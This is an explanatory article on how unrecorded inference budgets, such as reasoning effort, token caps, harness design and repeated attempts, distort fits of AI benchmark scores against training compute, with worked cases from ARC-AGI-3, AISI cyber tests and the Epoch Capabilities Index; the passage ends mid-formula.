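# Inference budgets in fits of AI capability against training compute

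## What a fit of capability to training compute is, and where the inference budget enters

A fit of capability to training compute is a line fitted to data on past AI models that relates their test scores to the amount of computation used to train them. Forecasters use such lines to predict a model's score from the computation planned for its training. The method was developed around language models that answered questions almost immediately. Since late 2024, the leading models have reasoned at length before answering. Testers can often set how long a model reasons, and its score changes with that setting, but most fits have no term for it.

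A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to set those weights. Most of it has traditionally gone into pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining compute is usually estimated as C = 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 then go through reinforcement learning, in which they receive feedback on their attempts, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Training compute includes this stage too, although the 6·N·D formula does not count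 it.

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the compute used to run a model after it has been trained. Each token takes roughly the same amount, so an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much compute as one that takes 100. A model is trained once, but it uses inference compute on every task, and the amount can vary between tasks. Forethought's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of using a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and only the normal amount on a more intuitive one.

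The inference budget is the limit on what a model can use for one task, in tokens, money, time or attempts. Part of it depends on reasoning effort, a developer's setting (low, medium, high, max) that changes how long the model reasons. The rest depends on the harness, the software around the model in a test, which includes its tools, memory handling, retries and stopping rules. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI allowed each of its models five tries at a patch on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. With a single try, the same models would have used less compute and probably scored lower.

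### The usual fit

In its simplest common form the fit is

S = a + b·log10(C) + d·t

where S is a model's capability score, C its training compute, t its release date in years from some starting point, and a a constant. The logarithm is there because scores have tended to rise by similar amounts each time compute multiplies. So b is the number of points that go with a tenfold increase in C among models of the same date, and people read it as the return to training compute. The coefficient d is the number of points that go with one more year at unchanged C. People read it as algorithmic progress, the part of the improvement that comes from better methods and data. Dividing d by b turns algorithmic progress into orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute: the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(d/b) each year. If b were 10 points and d were 5 points a year,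 that would be half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.

Published fits differ in how they measure capability and how they handle the date. The simplest has no date term. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose about 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute for models above 10²⁴ FLOP. On the mathematics test MATH Level 5, it rose about 17 points, with much more noise.

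Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, condensed results from 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, a method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then ran the regression above. They estimated d at 0.37 capability units a year, where the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is a little over half a unit. This means that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of around 20 a year, with a confidence interval from 7 to 40. They put more trust in a central estimate of about 6 times a year, which they got by estimating b within families of models that share a training recipe. Even before inference budgets are considered, the plain regression is fragile because, as they point out, training compute and algorithms have improved together, so the data provide little evidence about how much each contributed.

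*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a third version to 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It replaces the raw score y with its log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), which lets the fitted curve flatten near 0% and 100%. It also replaces t with three release periods and adds a term for each major developer. In this fit, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, and the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last.

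AI takeoff is a scenario in which AI systems do more and more of AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Models of takeoff need a rule that converts computation and research progress into capability, and a fit of this kind provides one. The coefficient d matters most when researchers use such a model to estimate how far capability could rise with a fixed stock of hardware.

### When one score per model was enough

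The equation uses one C, one t and one S for each model. This treats the score as a property of the weights, like the parameter count, although the score has always depended partly on inference compute. AlphaCode, a programming system that predates reasoning models, generated up to a million candidate solutions per problem and submitted the best ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment, *Large Language Monkeys*, that ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best result. On several benchmarks, the share of problems solved rose steadily with the number of runs, from about 20% to about 80%.

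Those were special arrangements, though, and they work best where someone can easily check whether a solution is right. For a chat model under ordinary test conditions, extra inference compute raised scores only a little. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, ends with a table that includes GPT-4o, an earlier model that answered without long reasoning. Taking the majority answer from 64 attempts instead of a single answer raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4% on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and from 50.6% to 56.1% on GPQA Diamond. The 5.5-point gain on GPQA Diamond took 64 times the compute, which works out to about 3 points per tenfold increase, compared with Denain's figure of 12 for training compute on the same test.

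Testers rarely counted more than one attempt per question, and Epoch AI's own evaluations counted only one. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, a model at the 95th percentile of training compute had used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Differences in how many tokens two chat models used per answer were a small source of noise compared with that spread.

### The o1 chart

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This made o1 much slower to run. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, needed 70 hours to test o1 on 400 puzzles, compared with 30 minutes each for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

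The o1 announcement included a chart with two panels. One plots o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The other plots the accuracy of a single answer against inference compute, and its slope is steeper. This inference panel became the standard picture of what had changed. Its points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord (2025) reads them as rising from about 20% to about 80% while inference compute grows by a factor of 100, which is about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase.

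A score that rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in budget is log-linear in the budget. With I for the inference budget and I₀ for some reference budget,

S(I) = S(I₀) + g·log10(I / I₀)

and on the o1 panel g is about 30 points. Doubling the budget buys about 9 points, and the next 9 points cost another doubling, of a budget that is already twice as large. ARC Prize used the word "log-linear" for this very chart and most of the field follows, although Forethought notes that the technically correct name is "linear-log", since the logarithm is on the horizontal axis. The same essay warns that a straight line on such an axis looks better than it is, because a steady gain in accuracy requires exponentially growing cost.

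The relation can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ord interprets the straight line as the middle of a longer S-shaped curve. He found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and roughly the same slope for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. Other combinations of model and test level off below 80% or rise at a different rate, often more slowly.

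OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, but because the scale is logarithmic, Ord could still read off a span of about two orders of magnitude. A later version of the chart with relative numbers confirmed this. Readers still can't tell how many tokens o1 needed to reach 50%, so they can't compare the chart with measurements of other models. The chart is best read as a historical record, drawn by the developer, of one early reasoning model's results on one contest. Applying its 30 points to a current model would require a new measurement.

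### One set of weights, many scores

The problem the chart illustrates persists. o1 has one value of C and one value of t, but its score ranges from 20% to 80% depending on its inference budget. A model's score as a function of its inference budget is its score curve, and the equation uses only one point on that curve. Whoever ran the test often chose that point, for reasons unrelated to any regression.

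In OpenAI's announcement, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximal test-time setting unless it said otherwise, so even the 74% comes from the high end of the compute range. If AIME scores rose with training compute at Denain's rate for MATH Level 5, 17 points per tenfold increase, the 60 points on the inference panel would match the gain from about three and a half orders of magnitude more training compute. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmarks differ.

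Differences in inference budget also distort comparisons between models. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its ARC-AGI scores reached 88%, against 32% for o1. Forethought's essay noted that none of the o3 results were run at the same inference cost as any of the o1 results. The high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark. According to the essay, o3 would probably still be better at equal cost, but the published results don't show by how much. A fit with one row for each model would have attributed the whole difference of 56 percentage points to training compute and a few months of calendar time.

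If later models have larger inference budgets and the fit leaves the budget out, the fit adds part of the budget's effect to d, which makes it look like algorithmic progress. If models with more training compute have larger budgets, part of the effect is added to b. Denain lists DeepSeek-R1 among the recent models that beat older ones of equal training compute, and takes this as a sign of algorithmic progress. But R1 is a reasoning model, so some of its lead must come from its longer answers, and a fit on C and t cannot separate out that part.

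Researchers who make these fits know about this difficulty and have handled it in different ways. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their dataset has no figures for inference compute and the comparison would therefore be biased. When they added the ten models back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Excluding reasoning models avoids the bias without changing the equation, but the resulting fit doesn't cover the current frontier.

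Ho and colleagues include models run with different inference budgets in their fit. They acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on inference compute, and where a model has results under several evaluation settings, they take the highest. Their row names include the budget, but the regression does not account for it. Claude Opus 4 with 16,000 tokens of thinking has a capability of 2.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000, four times as many, has 2.22. Taking the highest score is at least a consistent rule, but the highest score on record depends on how much the testers were willing to spend, which has differed between models.

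A third possibility is to give each setting its own row, as at least one large leaderboard now does. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which lists 548 configurations, each a base model under one reasoning or effort setting, all run in a single harness. An analyst using such data must choose between one row per configuration and one row per base model. Zhu measured how much the main factor behind twelve benchmarks shrinks after adjusting for release date. Its share of the common variance fell by 14.9 points with one row per configuration and by 24.1 points with one row per base model. These results fell on either side of the 15-point threshold fixed in advance, so the choice of row decided whether the hypothesis passed. However, the sample is small (96 rows in one case, 89 in the other) and the interval around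 the 14.9 runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the gap between the two results may be mostly noise.

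## Finding the inference budget behind a published score

An analyst needs an inference budget for every score in the fit, whether the dataset has one row per model or one per effort setting. Developers and testers rarely publish that budget as a single number, so the analyst has to assemble it from pieces in footnotes, methodology pages and run logs.

An inference budget is a limit, but many sources publish only how much inference a model used. The two can differ a lot, because a model stops early if it finds the answer early but may continue to the limit if it gets stuck. It is best to record both where both are available, and to label each figure as a limit or as actual use.

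### The parts of a budget

Reasoning effort is usually the easiest part of the budget to find. Each developer chooses its own labels, so "max" on one company's model has no fixed relation to "max" on another's. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the comparison used Astra's xhigh setting and Fable's maximum. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

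A token cap can apply to one model call or to the whole task. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently, caps non-reasoning models at 16,384 output tokens and reasoning models at the maximum their developers allow. When a question takes only one call, that cap is the whole limit. An agent, a model that works through a task in steps with tools, makes many calls, so the number of turns matters more. Artificial Analysis allows 500 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, which simulates long office projects, and 50 on AutomationBench-AA, which simulates work in business software.

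Agents also reread their own history at every turn. If each of 500 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the final history is 500,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 125 million tokens in total. An analyst can learn little from an agent's token count without knowing whether it includes this rereading.

Multiple attempts at a task are easy to confuse with repeated runs of a test. Artificial Analysis runs some tests three or five times and averages the results, so the score is still for a single attempt. It also retries automatically up to 30 times, but only when a connection fails. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the September 2026 model, gives two scores on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software: 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The second score has up to four times the budget. It also assumes that something outside the model can tell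 which attempt is right, and this feedback on correctness belongs in the record too. Without it, a user would have to pick one of the four answers and would get a lower score.

Tools can change a score as much as a new model can. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Programs that the model writes and runs also do computation that token counts don't include. Artificial Analysis limits this computation on AA-Briefcase by ending any command after 20 minutes and cutting off internet access.

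Analysts are most likely to overlook context management, which is how the harness handles the model's earlier work as a task grows long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test of its effect with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of puzzle games without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but the direction is plausible, since a model that loses its plan has to work it out again at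 every step.

Testers may also set limits in money, time or steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and puts the average cost at around $10 and the maximum below $60. AISI also gives comparable costs for tests by the security firm Irregular, which limited runs to 1,000 iterations: under $1 on average for easy challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few.

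### When a part is missing

The first place to look is the notes under the results. OpenAI states only after the last table of its GPT-5.5 announcement that it ran its own models at xhigh effort. The next place is the run's logs. Epoch AI publishes logs with token counts for most of the tests it runs, but not for MATH Level 5, and for the mathematics test FrontierMath it publishes them only for ten public questions. If a tester used a developer's programming interface (API) and doesn't mention effort, the default setting is a reasonable guess. The default for GPT-6 Astra is medium, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, but the headline score there is for the max setting.

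When only the cost of a run is known, the price list gives bounds on the number of tokens. At launch, GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost $50 per million, and cached input tokens, which the developer's servers have already processed and stored, cost $1 per million. One ARC-AGI-3 run discussed below cost $18,817, which would pay for 376 million output tokens or 18.8 billion cached ones. This range is so wide that a cost without a breakdown is nearly useless for estimating tokens on agent tasks. Cost gives a much better estimate for short questions, where output makes up most of the bill.

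If the inference budget is still uncertain, the analyst should record it as a range and run the fit at both ends. If scores on a test rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, a tenfold range in the budget leaves a 10-point uncertainty in how much of the score is due to inference. When that uncertainty is as large as the differences the fit is supposed to explain, it is better to drop the row.

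Unexplained differences between two scores can also have causes other than the budget. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes such differences to evaluation settings and says that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

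### What each unit hides

To put inference on the same scale as training compute, the analyst needs FLOP. For a model that processes T tokens,

F ≈ 2·Nₐ·T

where Nₐ is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token. In many recent models this is a small part of the total. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes 6 instead, as in the formula C = 6·N·D, because working out how to change the weights takes about 4 more. A model with 70 billion active parameters therefore spends about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on an answer of 10,000 tokens. Some 600 million such answers would use as much compute as training that model on 2 trillion tokens.

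The formula leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on all the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention adds about 4 × layers × width × context length operations per token, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention adds as many operations as the basic 2·Nₐ at a context of about 53,000 tokens. Long agent runs go well past that, so the formula can understate their compute by more than half. Caching tends to make the formula overstate compute, because cached text adds to attention but not to the 2·Nₐ term.

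Developers keep Nₐ secret for most leading models. An analyst can still compare settings of one model, because Nₐ cancels out and the ratio of tokens is roughly the ratio of FLOP. It doesn't cancel between models, since a token from a large model can take many times the compute of a token from a small one. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can have different token counts in two models. Recounting with one tokenizer would fix this for visible text but not for reasoning that the developer keeps hidden.

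Cost in dollars partly accounts for model size, since large models usually cost more per token, but it also depends on the developer's pricing. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for GPT-5.5 when a job can wait and 2.5 times the standard rate for priority, so the same tokens can differ fivefold in cost. Prices also change between models. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that the average cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index fell from $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra to $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Price cuts explain at least part of this drop and may explain all of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists cuts of 20% for input and output tokens and 60% for cached input. At the new prices, the old model's tokens would have cost between $2.50 and $4.99, depending on how much of the input was cached. The $4.00 lies inside that range, so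 on these figures the new model may have used fewer tokens, the same number, or more.

Wall-clock time is the weakest of the three. Running 64 attempts in parallel takes about as long as the slowest attempt but uses about 64 times the compute of one. Time also depends on how fast the developer serves the model, and OpenAI sells a mode for GPT-6 Astra that is up to twice as fast at twice the price. Time is still worth recording when the tester set a time limit.

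### Which point the main sources publish

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a statistical model like that of Ho and colleagues. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI merges a model's results across evaluation settings, such as thinking effort and inference provider, and keeps the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It merges only models that share both a name and a release date, so versions of GPT-4o from different days stay separate. It drops models with fewer than four benchmark scores and models released before 2023.

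When the index launched in late 2025, Epoch AI set the scale so that "GPT-5 (medium)" scored 150, as it explained in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A table in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* also includes effort in its row names, such as GPT-5 mini (medium) and GPT-5 nano (high). The current documentation gives the 150 to GPT-5 without a setting, so Epoch AI must have merged the settings after the launch, though it is unclear when. Anyone using an old copy of the index may want to check whether its row names include effort.

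Under the highest-score rule, an ECI value has no single inference budget behind it. One model's best results may come from max effort on one benchmark and high effort on another. The rule also favours models that testers have run at many settings. If six settings are equally good and differ only by chance, the best of the six scores will on average be about 1.3 standard errors above the true score. Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards because developers may publish only their best results. This makes the choice of results fairer but does not equalise budgets. To recover the budgets, the analyst has to go back to the separate benchmark results.

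Artificial Analysis gives each effort setting its own row and publishes what each setting used. At the max setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens over the whole index and took an average of 19.2 minutes per task. This makes Artificial Analysis one of the more useful sources for a fit that includes the budget, but budgets still differ between models because each reasoning model runs at its own developer's maximum. The listed cost of an old run can change without a new run, because Artificial Analysis calculates costs with current measurements of how much input comes from the cache. Scores can also change because it often revises the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 and 57 on version 5.0.1.

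AISI instead fixes the budget, capping every model at 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures cyber time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that it completes with 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what the best models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the horizon can't be calculated. Even with it, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

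A fixed cap is the easiest to enter in a fit because every row has the same budget, but it can still distort a trend. AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits, so a low cap understates their ability more than that of older models. On harder tasks, it would hide almost all of their ability. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for attacks of this kind and expects that scores would rise further with larger budgets.

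Similar caps do not make two sets of horizons comparable either. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, capped its runs at two million tokens, close to AISI's figure. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of about three hours, but at 50% reliability and on a different set of tasks.

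### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same hidden set of ARC-AGI-3 games. The first comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The second comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at six effort settings.

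| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Max effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, and a plot of the Standard scores against cost would slope downwards. A likely reason is that every action in a game uses tokens, so a model that does more reasoning, works out the game early and finishes in few actions can cost less than one that takes many aimless actions. Because the cost is partly a result of how well the model played, and not a limit that anyone set, an analyst should not use it as an inference budget.

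The effort label is an unreliable substitute for the inference budget. In the Standard harness, "none" beat "low" by almost 18 points, and scores across the six settings span 45 points. In the Provider Adapter they span only 3, partly because they are all close to 100%, and the order among the top five may well be noise. The model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at max effort. It also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, by ARC Prize's count, on the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses.

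Astra's 62.7% is the usable score for comparing models, because the other models on the leaderboard also have scores from the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that harness, 55 points below Astra. OpenAI's announcement set the 7.8% beside Astra's 99.9%, with a footnote on Astra's harness, and the resulting 92-point gap spread widely. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the gap without the caveat. A fit that used the 99.9% would have counted the 37 points between Astra's two scores as progress between the two models.

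ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with labels. ARC-AGI-3 is not among the ECI's benchmarks, so the case does not currently affect that index. If Epoch AI added it, the effect would depend largely on whether the harness counted as just another evaluation setting under the highest-score rule.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4

A missing budget can also hide progress. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that GPT-5.5 looked little better than GPT-5.4 when each model ran at its maximum setting, but clearly better when both used the same number of tokens. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that benchmarks with a single number per model obscure trends in capability.

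OpenAI's published scores, with both models at xhigh effort, fit the first half of his description on some tests. GPT-5.5 led by 0.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, by 0.8 on GPQA Diamond and by 0.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On other tests its lead was substantial even at xhigh, with 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and 11.7 on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 scored higher with fewer tokens on three coding tests, including SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

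To compare the models at equal tokens, the analyst moves GPT-5.5 along its own score curve up to the number of tokens that GPT-5.4 used. If GPT-5.5 used a fraction r of those tokens, and its score rises by g points per tenfold increase, then

gap at equal tokens = published gap + g·log10(1/r)

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.5 used half as many tokens and that g is 10 points. The correction is then 3 points, and the lead on SWE-Bench Pro grows from 0.9 to 3.9 points. The correction applies only while the score is still rising with more tokens. If GPT-5.5 had already reached its plateau, more tokens would not raise its score, and its advantage would be visible only at smaller budgets. Equal token counts also don't mean equal cost, because OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

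Newer models pose the same problem. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's smaller model from November 2026, scores 57 on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting, the same as GPT-6 Astra from September. A fit with one row per model at maximum effort would show no difference between them. But Mynavi News reports that Sol cost $1.01 per task, about a sixth of Astra's $6.24. Sol's prices per token are a fifth of Astra's for input and output and a tenth for cached input, so Astra's tokens would have cost between $0.62 and $1.25 at Sol's prices. Sol may therefore have used about as many tokens as Astra. How much compute it saved depends on the sizes of the two models, which OpenAI does not disclose.

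## Measuring how a score changes with the inference budget

The comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 used an illustrative value for g, the slope of the score curve, of 10 points per tenfold increase in the inference budget. To measure g, testers have to score a model on the same tasks at several budgets. They do this in more than one way, and the same model's curve can be steep under one method and flat under another.

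### Ways to trace a curve

The method that uses the least compute is to give the model one large budget and record its progress along the way. On agent tasks, the harness records the token count at which the model first submits a correct solution. If that happens after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a success only at budgets of 3 million tokens or more. On questions with a short answer, the tester can cut off the reasoning at several points and make the model answer with what it has so far.

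The tester can also start separate runs with different caps. If each cap is twice the previous one, the smaller runs together use about as many tokens as the largest, so the whole curve takes about twice as many tokens as a single long run. The curve will be bumpier, because each point comes from different runs and a model's output varies by chance.

Another option is to vary the number of attempts and keep the length of each one fixed, so the budget grows in multiples of one attempt.

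Plotting accuracy against the number of tokens used in each run at a single setting doesn't show how the score changes with the budget, because harder problems lead to longer answers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested nine models on eight kinds of reasoning task and found that longer answers were sometimes a sign that a model was struggling. Such a plot can therefore show accuracy falling with length even where a larger budget would help.

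The methods can give different scores for the same reasoning. Suppose a model has the right answer after 4,000 tokens, spends a while checking it, changes its mind and submits a wrong answer at 8,000. A tester who stops it at 5,000 tokens and demands an answer gets the right one. A cap that ends the run at 5,000 leaves no answer, so the score is zero. At 8,000 tokens, a rule that credits any correct answer along the way counts the question as solved, although a user would have received the wrong answer.

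Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define the curve by what the user receives:

G(B) = E[U(ô_B)]

Here ô_B is the answer that the whole system returns when its budget is B, U is the score of that answer, and E is the average over tasks and over the randomness in the system. Under this definition, G does not have to rise with B. A curve that gives credit for any correct answer produced along the way can never fall, and it is only an upper bound on G unless something outside the model can pick out the correct answer.

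Hariri and colleagues also object to treating the budget as a single number. A system can use the same tokens on one long line of reasoning, on many complete attempts from which it picks one, or on a search that drops unpromising partial solutions early. In a large AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam with 5 million tokens, six models averaged 41.7% with the single run and 60.6% with the ten. Below about 219,000 tokens, the single run did better. On FrontierMath, ten runs overtook one only at 9 to 10 million tokens, the top of the tested range, and led by less than 3 points. Three of the six models did worse there with ten runs than with one. A short attempt at a problem that takes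 a long time to work out is mostly wasted, so splitting the budget helps only when each part is large enough to make progress on the problem.

### When the model knows its budget

If a harness cuts a model off without warning, a run with a cap of 1 million tokens is, apart from chance, the same as the first million tokens of a longer run. If the model can see its budget, the two can differ. With 1 million tokens, a model may start with a quick method. With 10 million, it may start by surveying the whole problem and have nothing to submit after the first million. The curve from the long run would then understate what the model can do with a small budget.

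Information about the budget can also change where an agent's score levels off. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that ordinary agents on information-seeking tasks often stopped improving as their budget of tool calls grew, because they lacked information about how many calls remained. A small plug-in that kept them informed of the remaining budget let them make better use of larger budgets. So a plateau may come from the harness rather than the model's ability.

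Models probably differ in how well they use information about their budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents in four environments to predict, at each step, a range for how much more budget they would need, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Skill at this correlated only weakly with general strength, at about 0.35. That figure is very rough because it comes from only five agents, but it gives no reason to assume that telling models their budget moves all curves by the same amount. An analyst who combines curves from several testers should check whether each harness disclosed the budget.

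### Why the middle of a curve is nearly straight

A benchmark score can rise steadily with the inference budget even if each task jumps from failure to success. In a hypothetical benchmark of ten tasks, a model solves each task if its budget reaches a certain threshold and fails otherwise. The thresholds are 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million tokens. The model then scores 10% with 1,000 tokens, 40% with 10,000, 70% with 100,000 and 100% with 1 million. That is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in the budget, the same slope that Ord read off the o1 chart.

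In this picture, g is the share of tasks whose thresholds fall within a given tenfold range of budgets. The curve is straight where the thresholds are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. It is flat below the easiest task's threshold and above the hardest's, and if most thresholds lie in the middle, it bends into an S. If the model can't solve three of the ten tasks at any budget, the score levels off at 70%. The slope therefore depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the model, and a value of g from one benchmark doesn't necessarily apply to another.

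Real models don't have sharp thresholds, but chance produces much the same result. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Take four problems with p equal to 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%.

| Attempts | p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% |
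| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% |

The problem for which p = 5% goes from very unlikely to be solved to almost certain to be solved as the inference budget grows by two orders of magnitude. The average score rises by 22 to 25 points at every step, because each new problem starts being solved at about the budget where the previous one is almost always solved.

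Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. But across 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, the average success rate of a family of small language models followed a much slower rule:

average success rate ≈ exp(−A·k^(−m))

Here A and m are constants for one model and one benchmark. They proved that this rule holds for large k if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of p across problems is proportional to p^(m−1) near zero. A small m means that the benchmark has many problems the model almost never solves, so the score improves slowly as k grows. Over a few orders of magnitude of k, the formula can look like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but unlike a line it never exceeds 100%.

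With this result, a tester can estimate how p varies across problems from a smaller number of attempts and calculate the rest of the curve, instead of running thousands of attempts. In tests on artificial data with a known m, Schaeffer and colleagues recovered m as accurately as an ordinary curve fit did with 100 to 10,000 times the compute. The method is weakest for problems with very low p. A problem that a model fails 100 times in a row may have a p of 0.5% or of zero, and the extrapolation relies on an assumed distribution to estimate how many there are of each.

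### Repeated attempts need a way to recognise a correct answer

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. They didn't need new attempts for every point on the curve. If a model solves a problem in c of n attempts, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

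1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

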